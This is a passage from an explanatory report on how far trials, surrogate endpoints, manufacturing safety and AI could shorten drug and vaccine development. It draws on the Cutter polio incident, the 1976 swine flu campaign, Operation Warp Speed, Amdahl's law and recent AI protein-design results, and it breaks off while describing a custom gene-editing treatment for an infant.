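The drug did not help patients who were breathing without extra oxygen, and may have harmed them. Before the trial, experts disagreed about steroids, and the World Health Organization advised against using them routinely. RECOVERY also found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were already giving to COVID-19 patients. An analyst might have guessed one of these results beforehand, but doctors had no good way to know which guess to trust.

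RECOVERY had to be large because the overall benefit was modest. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 25.7 to 22.9 percent, a trial needs about 5,000 patients in each of two equal groups. For the much bigger fall among patients on ventilators, about 320 per group would be enough. RECOVERY shows that a trial can still detect a modest effect quickly if patients can join easily.

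Some of RECOVERY's speed came from what it studied. The patients were already in the hospital, the outcome occurred within a month, and doctors already knew dexamethasone's side effects. A trial of a new vaccine has none of these advantages. Still, RECOVERY's online enrollment and use of existing records would suit many other trials, and neither requires a better drug.

### When the outcome takes years

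Osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mostly affects women after menopause, is a good test of whether better prediction makes trials shorter. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that in women, and the rat's response to a drug predicts a patient's response well. Teslo credits this animal model for the 83.7 percent success rate of osteoporosis drugs in phase 3, compared with an average of 57.8 percent across diseases.

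Phase 3 trials that measure fractures typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, and they depend on falls and other illnesses as well as on bone strength.

The arithmetic is similar to that for vaccines. Suppose a trial has 6,000 people in each group, 1 percent of the comparison group have a relevant fracture each year, and a new drug prevents 30 percent of these fractures. Researchers would need about 330 fractures for a 90 percent chance of showing any benefit. Participants would have about 102 a year, so the trial would take a little over three years.

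If the drug prevented 60 percent of fractures, about 50 fractures would be enough, and the trial would record them in about seven months. An outstanding drug could therefore shorten even these trials in principle, but it would need time to strengthen the bones first, and doctors would want to know whether years of treatment were safe. Many patients can also already get effective drugs, so a new one may have to show an improvement over those, and that improvement is usually smaller.

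Teslo reports that only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, and she blames the cost of the trials. Her comparison does not rule out competition from cheap older drugs as another reason. But osteoporosis supports her main point about time, because trials in this field still last for years even though researchers can already predict success unusually well.

### When a surrogate can replace the outcome

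Using bone density instead of fractures as a surrogate endpoint could shorten osteoporosis trials more than a better rat model could. Bone density, which doctors measure with a scan, changes in most treated patients within a year or two, but only a few break a bone in that time. Each participant therefore provides useful information, so a trial can be much smaller as well as shorter.

The effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo attributes the delay mainly to institutions. Companies held the data from past trials separately, the FDA's process was long and unclear, and nobody had much reason to pay for work that would help every company equally.

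Some caution was reasonable, because higher bone density has not always meant fewer fractures. In a trial published in 1990, women with osteoporosis took fluoride or a placebo for four years. Fluoride raised spinal bone density by 35 percent, but the new bone was apparently weak. Fluoride did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had about three times as many fractures elsewhere as those who took the placebo.

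Relying on a misleading surrogate can also lead to deaths. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When researchers later compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, as did 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that doctors were measuring but caused more dangerous ones.

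A surrogate is safest when, across many trials, treatments that improved it also improved the real outcome by a predictable amount. Showing that patients with better readings tend to do better is not enough. The evidence should also come from several kinds of drug, since a new kind may affect the surrogate by a different route, as fluoride did. Even then, a surrogate replaces only the test of benefit, so researchers still need enough patients and time to find side effects.

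For COVID-19 vaccines, the obvious surrogate was the level of neutralizing antibodies. By the summer of 2020, researchers knew that Pfizer's vaccine raised this level in younger volunteers to 3.8 times the average in a group of recovered patients. That was encouraging, but nobody knew how much antibody a person needed, so researchers could not tell from this result whether the vaccine's efficacy was 60 percent or 95 percent.

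The large trials supplied the missing evidence. *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies after vaccination* describes how Moderna's researchers took blood four weeks after the second dose and later compared antibody levels between people who became ill and those who did not. Pfizer's trial had too few cases among vaccinated people for researchers to make this comparison when the first results came out. A trial can quickly show that a very effective vaccine works, but so few vaccinated people fall ill that researchers have little data on what protects people.

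When new variants appeared, regulators authorized updated vaccines based largely on antibody results, without waiting for another trial to count infections. Two months of human testing is therefore much more plausible for an update to a proven vaccine than it was for the first COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

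## What risks were accepted, and who bore them?

Shorter testing leaves more to learn once a product is in use, so some of the risk moves from trial volunteers to the public. Haste can also waste money, let faulty products out of factories and damage public trust.

Wasted money is the easiest of these risks to accept because a government can weigh the likely loss beforehand. American taxpayers helped pay for several COVID-19 vaccines that came late or not at all, but the spending did not make anyone ill. A badly made vaccine, however, can injure people who had no say in the decision to hurry.

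### The Cutter incident

In 1955 the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. *Fast Tracking*, a 2022 review of accelerated vaccines, cites its move from large trials to a license in one year as an example of what a committed government and public can do. Officials announced the trial's success on April 12 and, under political pressure, licensed the vaccine within a day, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026).

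Thirteen days later, health officials learned that a child in Chicago had become paralyzed about a week after receiving vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California. They had reports of six cases by the next day, and Cutter recalled its vaccine the day after that. On May 7 the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination until inspectors had checked every manufacturer, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002).

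Some of Cutter's vaccine contained live virus. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the subject, Treanor (2006) describes several causes. Manufacturers did not fully understand the process for killing the virus, their safety tests could miss small amounts that survived, and one of the three strains in the vaccine was extremely virulent. A switch to glass filters at one step was also a major cause, because the new filters let through clumps of cell debris that shielded the virus inside the clumps from the formaldehyde used to kill it.

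The trial could not have revealed this problem, because nobody in it received Cutter's vaccine. Cutter had made some for the trial, but the organizers used vaccine from only the two largest producers to keep the product uniform. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes how safety checks changed after the trial. During the trial, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government all tested the vaccine for safety. After licensing, officials released most batches based on the manufacturer's records and completed their own tissue-culture tests for live virus on only about half. The records also left out batches that a company had thrown away, so officials could not see how often the process for killing the virus failed. When they later examined the manufacturers' full experience, they learned that live virus had fairly often survived after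 it should have been dead.

By late May the Public Health Service had counted 69 polio cases among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, a rate of 17 per 100,000, compared with less than 1 per 100,000 for four other manufacturers. Officials eventually reviewed 260 cases, according to *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*. Only 94 had received the vaccine. Another 126 were family members who had caught the virus from vaccinated children, and 40 were other people in the community. Dhawan and colleagues report 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also reports 70,000 mild infections, which must be an estimate, since doctors would have missed most of them.

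The Public Health Service partly blamed speed, writing that the vaccine had moved from experiment to large-scale production with unprecedented speed and that this created problems only knowledge and experience could solve. That explanation is too kind to the agency, which was explaining its own failure of oversight. In March 1954, two of the first six experimental batches had failed the government's safety tests, and two more had failed the manufacturers' tests. Dhawan and colleagues note that the Swedish virologist Sven Gard had also presented evidence that Salk's method did not reliably kill the virus. Officials had reasons to keep the stricter testing, although it would have delayed vaccinations just before the summer polio season.

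The government then required more sensitive tests at two points in production and turned its guidelines into binding rules. It sent scientists into the plants while they were making vaccine, set up a national polio surveillance unit, and created a separate division with more staff to regulate vaccines. That division later became part of the FDA.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976, a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected more than 200 Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. People under 50 had no antibodies to it. Officials had little time to act, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). Manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs, had just finished that year's supply and were about to slaughter the roosters. Once they did, they could not restart production for several months.

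A memo to the health secretary argued that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness." President Gerald Ford agreed to offer vaccine to the whole population, and the government budgeted $137 million. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but keeping it in storage.

The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the increase at about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, more than seven times the normal risk. For 45 million people, that is about 450 extra cases. Between 3 and 10 percent of Guillain-Barré patients die, and a fifth still cannot walk after six months,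 so the vaccine may have caused 14 to 45 deaths and left about 90 people unable to walk six months later.

Federal officials stopped the campaign on December 16. The expected pandemic never came, and nobody found the virus outside Fort Dix, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*.

Officials took their biggest risk when they decided to vaccinate people before the virus had spread. Storing the vaccine instead would have risked the same money without injuring anyone. Haste in testing mattered less, because manufacturers used a familiar method and researchers ran the largest field trials of flu vaccines up to that time. A slower trial of the same size would also have missed the nerve disease.

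Sencer and Millar answer that flu could have spread faster than anyone could organize vaccinations. Sencer had a reason to defend the campaign, since he ran the federal disease control agency at the time and lost that job over it, but the numbers support him on this point. At 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating about 218 million Americans would have taken 48 weeks. By October, though, eight months had passed without an outbreak elsewhere, and storing the vaccine looked much more attractive than it had in March. But Sencer and Millar concede that making the program a presidential initiative had made it harder to change.

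### The Emergent plant in Baltimore

Operation Warp Speed had its own manufacturing failure. In May 2020 the government gave Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract to help make the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. Federal inspectors had visited the plant in April and reported poorly trained employees and inadequate separation between production areas. In June the FDA told the company that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial production. These details come from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The report was prepared for two Democratic committee leaders, who had a political interest in criticizing the Trump administration, but it quotes extensively from the companies' emails.

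Emergent started making AstraZeneca's vaccine in July 2020, before it had fixed all its problems. Microbes spoiled several batches that fall, which AstraZeneca's experts blamed partly on poor cleaning. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found that a batch of its own vaccine had failed a test. Emergent's staff had not decontaminated or disposed of waste properly, and material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had got into the batch.

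The table combines the staff report with an August 2022 update by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022).

| Period of production | Rejected for quality problems, million doses | Expired while in quarantine | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2021 shutdown | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 225 | 0 | 0 |

The government had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it canceled the contract. AstraZeneca had paid the company more than $21 million for failed batches.

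Haste probably made the failure worse. The government needed factories immediately, and Emergent filled the plant with temporary workers with little or no industry experience. But executives had known about weak quality control for years. Emergent employees also removed warning tags from two containers about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, and put them back later that day.

Emergent's failure wasted a great deal of vaccine but, unlike Cutter's, did not cause an outbreak. Johnson & Johnson detected the contamination in a test, and the FDA held the remaining doses until further testing showed which were safe to release.

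### Harms too rare for a trial to find

A trial of 30,000 people usually gives the vaccine to only about 15,000 of them, so it will probably miss a harm that affects one person in 100,000. A result of no cases is only modestly reassuring. For a group of n people, it rules out, with 95 percent confidence, harms more common than about:

3 ÷ n

Researchers who vaccinate 15,000 people have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one in 5,000. They would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have the same chance of seeing a harm that affects one in 100,000.

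One case would not prove much, because people also get these illnesses without being vaccinated. About 1.5 people in a million normally develop Guillain-Barré syndrome in any six-week period. With ten extra cases per million, as in 1976, a trial would need more than a million people in each group for a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The next table shows how many cases a trial with 15,000 vaccinated people should expect from three known harms.

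| Vaccine | Harm | Cases per million | Expected cases among 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 swine flu | Guillain-Barré syndrome | 10 extra | 0.15 |
| Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 | blood clots with low platelets | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| Pfizer/BioNTech, second dose, boys aged 16–17 | inflammation of the heart muscle | 106 | 1.6, if all were boys of that age |

Johnson & Johnson paused its large trial in October 2020 after a 25-year-old man developed a clot in his brain, but investigators found no clear link to the vaccine and the trial resumed. A pattern of clotting became visible only after millions of people had received the vaccine. On April 13, 2021, US officials paused its use because of six reports of clots among about 6.8 million doses, then lifted the pause ten days later with a warning. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and that May the FDA restricted the vaccine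 mainly to people who could not or would not take another.

Most of the boys and young men who developed heart inflammation recovered quickly. The inflammation usually began within a week of the injection, and the clots within three weeks, so longer follow-up of the same volunteers would have helped little.

Rapid vaccination increases the number of people exposed before anyone notices a problem. Suppose a vaccine causes ten extra cases of an illness per million people vaccinated, and doctors need four weeks to recognize the problem and stop the campaign. At the 1976 pace, another 18 million people would receive the vaccine in those four weeks, and about 180 of them would fall ill. At a tenth of that pace, about 18 would. But in a serious epidemic, the slower campaign would leave millions of people unprotected. More than 3,000 Americans died of COVID-19 on an average day in January 2021.

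### Who pays for injuries

After the Cutter incident, the families of two children who had developed polio sued Cutter. The jury found the company not negligent but still liable, because its vaccine, sold to prevent polio, had caused the disease. An appeals court upheld this result, as *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19* explains. Treanor is convinced by Offit's argument that this kind of liability later almost destroyed the American vaccine industry.

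In January 1976, before the Fort Dix outbreak, the disease control agency proposed compensating people for vaccine injuries, reasoning that vaccination also protects the community. A member of the Surgeon General's staff sent the proposal back with the note "This is not a problem." Later that year, manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine unless the government protected them from injury claims, and the government gave in. Sencer and Millar think the dispute persuaded many people that something was wrong with the vaccine.

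Companies have a reasonable case for liability protection, because in an emergency a government may ask them to supply millions of healthy people with a product before anyone can know its rare harms. Attaran and Wilson (2015), in *The Ebola Vaccine, Iatrogenic Injuries, and Legal Liability*, warn that companies are less likely to develop emergency vaccines without this protection. They propose combining it with no-fault compensation, so that injured people do not have to prove a company did something wrong.

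The United States has had a program to compensate people injured by routine vaccines since the 1980s, but most COVID-19 injury claims had to go through a separate, less generous one. It gave people only one year from vaccination to file a claim, did not pay for pain and suffering, and allowed no appeal to a court. A 2005 law also protected the makers of emergency products from nearly all lawsuits except those over willful misconduct. By mid-2024 the program had received more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims and decided about a quarter of them, but had found fewer than 100 people eligible for payment. Many claims probably had no connection to the product, but delays and strict rules still left some injured people to bear the costs of a risk the government had taken on everyone's behalf.

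### Did Operation Warp Speed lower the safety standard?

Supporters of Operation Warp Speed often say that it took risks with money but not with safety. GAO's findings mostly support this claim, because the companies kept the early safety checks that normally come before a large trial. The two vaccines authorized in December 2020 were also tested in larger trials than many ordinary vaccines are.

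The two-month follow-up and the overlap between animal studies and human trials meant that people took the vaccines when researchers knew less than usual about their safety. Critics can fairly call this a risk to patients, even though it turned out well.

Manufacturing is the clearest exception. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, told congressional staff that the agency had given Emergent some leniency even though the plant was not following required practices. He admitted that the FDA had wrongly assumed Emergent's experience would be enough. The program largely kept the usual standard for testing whether vaccines worked or caused common side effects, but it shortened the follow-up and, at one important plant, tolerated worse manufacturing practices.

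### Speed and public trust

Trust is harder to measure than doses or injuries. By late August 1955, only 6.5 million children had received the polio vaccine instead of the planned 20 million, according to Time. The shortfall does not measure how many parents refused, because the government had also stopped vaccinations and delayed production. Polio vaccination recovered well enough for US cases to fall from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. The 1976 campaign did more lasting damage, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, which describes a loss of confidence in officials and sustained effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines.

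Pew Research Center polls show that the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development worried Americans before they saw any results. The share who said they would take a vaccine fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September. That month, 78 percent were more worried that approval would come too quickly than too slowly. Willingness rose to 60 percent in November, when the first trial results appeared, and by February 2021, 69 percent had received a dose or planned to. Good results evidently reassured many people, although the polls cannot separate worries about speed from distrust of the politicians promoting the vaccine.

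Political support for messenger RNA vaccines later weakened. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, defended the 2025 cancellation of federal projects by saying that the vaccines did not protect well against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Madad argues in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that the decision reversed scientific progress and put millions of lives at risk.

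Messenger RNA technology survived the cuts. The FDA refused to review Moderna's messenger RNA flu vaccine in early 2026 but later agreed to, and in June its advisers unanimously supported the vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). The FDA had approved it by mid-August, but Pecci (2026) warns in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* that skepticism about messenger RNA could limit the vaccine's use. Cancer research also continued, and scientists presented more than 130 studies related to messenger RNA cancer vaccines at a major meeting in Chicago (Steenhuysen, 2026, *Cancer vaccines based on mRNA advance, despite US cuts*).

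Operation Warp Speed's haste alone does not explain the cuts. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before the pandemic. The cuts also singled out messenger RNA, although the program had hurried vaccines based on other technologies too, including Johnson & Johnson's, which caused the deadly clots. The program's speed gave critics an argument, and the vaccines' widespread use made them a target, but nobody has shown how much either contributed to the decision.

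### What better prediction could prevent

Better prediction could prevent many manufacturing failures, because warning signs appear in the factory before a bad product reaches anyone. In 1955 a careful analyst with records of every discarded polio vaccine batch might have noticed that the process for killing the virus was unreliable. An AI could check such records continuously. But at Emergent, inspectors, customers and consultants had already given clear warnings. The company and the government needed to act on them, even if that meant losing production.

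Rare injuries are much harder to predict. Researchers might someday identify a dangerous vaccine from its chemistry or find out which people are vulnerable, but they would need examples of the injury to check their predictions. Vaccine use supplied those examples for heart inflammation. Once doctors knew that young men faced the highest risk after a second dose, US officials could suggest a longer gap between doses to reduce that risk.

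Software that monitors health records could help doctors notice a pattern sooner. In the example of a campaign that takes four weeks to stop, cutting the delay to two weeks would prevent about 90 of the 180 later cases. It could not prevent the first few, because doctors need those cases to detect the problem.

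## How much time could AI remove?

AI can speed up some steps in developing a medicine far more than others, so the time it saves overall depends on how long the remaining steps take. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, pointed out a similar limit in 1967: making one part of a computer faster helps only with the work that part does. Engineers now call this Amdahl's law. If a share f of the total time goes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

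1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half of a job is done ten times as fast, that half takes 5 percent of the original time and the other half still takes 50 percent, so the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the faster half took no time, the whole job would go only twice as fast.

### A vaccine and an ordinary drug

Moderna designed its vaccine in 2 of the 342 days between the publication of the virus's sequence and the vaccine's US authorization, so f is 0.6 percent. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved those 2 days. The table compares this saving with those from some other improvements.

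| Change to Moderna's schedule | Total days | Time saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design takes no time | 340 | 0.6% | 1.01 |
| Everything except human testing goes ten times faster | 267 | 22% | 1.28 |
| Phase 3 takes half as long | 279 | 18% | 1.23 |
| The wait between first human dose and phase 3 halves | 276 | 19% | 1.24 |

The second row covers the design, the first doses, the preparation for the first trial and the FDA's decision, which together took 83 days. Human testing took the other 259 days, so even cutting those 83 days to zero would have made the program only 1.32 times faster.

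Discovery takes up much more of the schedule for an ordinary drug. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), a post on a biotech investment blog, estimates that discovery takes about the first four years of a process lasting a decade or more. OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development and 12 to 15 years for the whole process. The next table assumes four years of discovery, one year of animal tests, 8.3 years of human trials and ten months of review, with no overlap, for a total of 14.1 years.

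| Change to an ordinary drug's schedule | Total years | Time saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery goes ten times faster | 10.5 | 26% | 1.34 |
| Discovery takes no time | 10.1 | 28% | 1.40 |
| Trials take 20 percent less time | 12.4 | 12% | 1.13 |
| Trials take half as long | 10.0 | 29% | 1.42 |
| Discovery goes ten times faster and trials take half as long | 6.4 | 55% | 2.22 |

Halving the length of clinical trials would save slightly more time than eliminating discovery. But AI that only sped up discovery could still bring a drug to patients almost four years sooner.

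The chief executive of Novartis has forecast that AI could cut drug development from 12 years to 7 or 8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Eliminating four years of discovery would cut the total to 8 years, but reaching 7 would also require faster trials or animal tests.

### What these calculations miss

The answer depends partly on when we start counting. Moderna's 342 days leave out the years that scientists spent learning to modify RNA and lock the spike protein into shape. For penicillin, 15 and a half years passed between Fleming's discovery and the first large tank factory, and for about nine of them hardly anyone tried to turn it into a medicine. If an AI had noticed penicillin's promise immediately, f would have been 58 percent, and the same work could have finished 2.4 times faster. An AI that arrived in 1941, when the American program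 began, could not have saved any of those nine years.

Amdahl's law also describes the delay for one project, while AI might let people run many more projects. Suppose a company puts ten drugs into human trials each year. At OpenAI's success rate of 7.9 percent, it can expect about 0.8 approvals a year. If AI helped it start 100 equally good drugs each year, it could eventually expect about 8 approvals a year, although each drug would take as long as before. Intelligence alone would not produce this gain, because the company would also need ten times as many volunteers and much more money.

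The Novartis forecast also has the success rate doubling, from 8 to 16 percent, which would double the number of approvals without testing more candidates. For a disease that few companies work on, this could greatly shorten the wait for a treatment, even if trials took just as long. Suppose researchers test one drug at a time and each failure takes three years. At 8 percent, they would have an average of 11.5 failures before a success, which would take about 35 years. At 16 percent, they would average 5.25 failures over about 16 years, so patients would get a treatment almost two decades sooner.

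Finally, the law applies to a fixed set of steps, but a good idea can remove one. In early February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a London company, suggested in *The Lancet* that baricitinib, an arthritis pill, might help people with COVID-19. They had found it by using the company's software to search existing drugs. Nobody had to design the drug or test it in animals from scratch, and doctors already knew its main side effects. The FDA authorized it for emergency use about nine and a half months later and fully approved it for COVID-19 in 2022.

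Baricitinib is a good example of AI replacing years of work, but doctors still had to test whether the drug helped patients. The software suggested it as a promising candidate in February 2020, when no one could have used the software to predict how much the drug would reduce deaths. In RECOVERY, the British hospital trial, 12 percent of patients who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14 percent of those who did not. Hydroxychloroquine had also seemed promising, but it did not reduce deaths among hospital patients when it was tested.

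### Jones's model of research bottlenecks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) generalizes Amdahl's argument. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, asks how much faster a field would progress on the same budget if AI became extremely good at some of its research tasks. He considers the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest.

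If r is the amount of work done on each task, the rate of progress is proportional to:

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ measures how strong the bottlenecks are, with lower values meaning stronger bottlenecks. When θ is 1, total output is an ordinary average of the output of each task. When θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, which depends much more on the smallest values. Suppose a field has two equally important tasks, both with an output of 1, and AI raises one of them to a million. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to about 2. Amdahl's law also uses a harmonic mean to combine speeds.

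Jones thinks −1 is a reasonable value of θ for many fields. An earlier study he worked on estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and the median was about −1. But that study was based on differences between the people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve.

About a third of research spending goes to equipment, materials, buildings and other non-labor inputs. If everything in this third became infinitely productive and θ were −1, research would go 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law alone would give a speedup of 1.5, because two-thirds of the work would remain. But the laboratory could also move the money it had spent on non-labor inputs to the remaining work, speeding that up by another factor of 1.5. If AI could improve only half of the non-labor tasks, the overall speedup would be 1.44.

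Research speeds up much more when AI also takes over work that people do now. The table shows Jones's upper limits, which assume that machines become infinitely good at everything they do. The 50 percent row comes from applying his formula to a case between the ones he gives.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

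On these assumptions, a tenfold speedup requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the research tasks that people do. Jones applies this to Amodei's forecast and concludes that even millions of artificial geniuses would fall short if they could not do most of those tasks. Amodei could accept the calculation and still defend his forecast, because he imagines AI running experiments through robots and human assistants. They would then disagree about how many tasks in medicine such a system could do.

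Jones expects large gains in mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and possibly only modest gains in drug development, where experiments matter more. The model may even overstate the gains in medicine, because it assumes that a laboratory can speed up the remaining tasks by spending more on them. Money can pay for more trial sites, but a trial that measures fractures still has to wait for patients' bones to break. But the laboratory could spend the money on trials of other drugs instead, which would speed up the field even if it didn't speed up any single drug.

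The history of drug development offers some evidence that bottlenecks strongly limit the gains from better tools. OpenAI reports that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. DNA sequencing improved a billionfold over part of that period, and one method of making large numbers of chemicals improved 800-fold. If those steps had been the main limits, drugs should have become much cheaper to develop. But regulators also began to demand more evidence, and new drugs had to compete with good older ones, so we can't infer from the decline how little the tools helped.

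### Designing molecules in days

AI has clearly made some early steps faster. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes asking Claude models to design small proteins that would bind to each of 15 targets. Many medicines work by binding to a target. Claude ran existing protein-design programs on its own for 24 to 48 hours, doing work that can take a specialist weeks or months per target. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs and found that 354 bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

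The laboratory tests still took weeks. Suppose designing a protein used to take six weeks and testing it took four. Cutting the design time to two days would make that step 21 times faster, but the whole process would be only 2.3 times faster, falling from ten weeks to a little over four. Anthropic also notes that small binding proteins are not a standard type of drug and that finding one is only the first step toward a medicine.

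Claude's results varied a lot by target. In one of Anthropic's tests, 40 percent of its designs bound a protein called RBX1, compared with 3.7 percent of entries in an earlier public competition. None of its 90 designs for a smooth bacterial protein definitely bound. A less capable Claude model succeeded on one difficult target where a more capable one failed, and Anthropic does not know why. Researchers therefore still need laboratory tests to find out which designs work, even when the design software is very good.

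A second experiment shows that AI could also save days by starting an analysis immediately, even if it takes longer than a chemist to do it. Anthropic gave Claude the two raw measurements of a chemical made by a contract laboratory, and Claude identified the chemical's main features and purity in 23 minutes. The laboratory's records showed only about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the measurements, but its finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Most of those four days must have gone on other work and waiting.

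In November 2026 OpenAI published protein designs in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its GPT-6.2 model proposed the proteins' shapes by reasoning and writing code, while specialized programs supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), which notes that RFdiffusion, a specialized program, achieved 19 percent in its original paper. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they are weak evidence about which approach is better.

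GPT-6 did better when it started with an antibody that already worked. The models redesigned parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. They also redesigned parts of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 still bound, 凤凰网 reports.

Not every AI company has reached human trials, even with more money and better models. Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, and the company raised another $5 billion in November 2026. It reports good preclinical results and says the money will help move its first programs toward human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts its total funding at $7.7 billion. The five years since its founding are about the normal time from the start of discovery to the first human trial, though the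 company has spent part of that time building software that may speed up later drugs.

Anthropic has also started developing drugs itself, including treatments for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) describes work with six partners, among them the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb. The company says it learned how Claude can help and how Claude still needs to improve. Several months of early research cannot show whether any of the resulting drugs will work in patients.

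### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Rentosertib is one of the best tests so far of how much time AI could remove, because AI helped choose its target as well as design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gradually makes breathing harder. OpenAI reports that the drug's maker, Insilico Medicine, chose the target and a candidate in 18 months and reached phase 1 in under 30 months. In the assumed schedule for an ordinary drug, those steps take five years.

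The company published its phase 2a results in June 2025, more than three years after phase 1 began. Researchers in China had randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and the share of patients with side effects was similar in all the groups. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhea.

The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcefully breathe out. This rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters among the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters among the 17 on placebo. That is encouraging for a disease that usually gets worse, but the two groups' ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Rentosertib could easily look less impressive in a large trial, which for this disease usually follows hundreds of patients for about a year.

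The success rates of AI-discovered drugs suggest that AI is better at making safe, usable molecules than at predicting which ones will treat a disease. Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 molecules that AI-focused companies and their partners had put into human trials by late 2023, of which 67 were still in trials. The figures below compare the success rates they found for completed trials with Chancellor's rates for the whole industry.

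| Stage | AI-discovered molecules that succeeded | Success rate | Industry rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 28% |

The phase 1 difference is probably too large to be luck. But the AI group included some existing drugs that companies were testing for new uses, and these were already less likely to have safety problems. Chancellor also counts drugs differently, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Ten phase 2 trials are too few to show an improvement, since 4 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

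A fast start does not guarantee a good drug, either. OpenAI credits Exscientia, a British company, with producing the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials in under 12 months. Exscientia's partner dropped the drug after phase 1.

Whether an AI-designed drug has passed phase 3 depends on what counts as AI. OpenAI reports that none had by mid-2025. That December, the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its original designers chose the molecule using physics simulations and machine learning. They aimed at a target that another approved psoriasis drug already blocked, so they did not have to use the simulations to find out what causes the disease. Baricitinib won full approval for COVID-19, but researchers had used AI only to find a new use for an existing drug.

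As of late 2026, AI has greatly improved early drug design and helped produce some promising drugs, but it has not yet been shown to shorten the whole path from an idea about a disease to an approved medicine. Researchers began many of these drugs with much weaker AI than they have now, so the results may underestimate what current models can do. Results for most drugs designed with current models are still years away.

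### A treatment made for one baby

In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, the first dose of a gene-editing drug that scientists had made for him in about six months. KJ was born with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme that helps the liver remove ammonia from the body. About half of babies with the early form of this disease die in infancy. The drug was a base editor, which changes a single letter of DNA.

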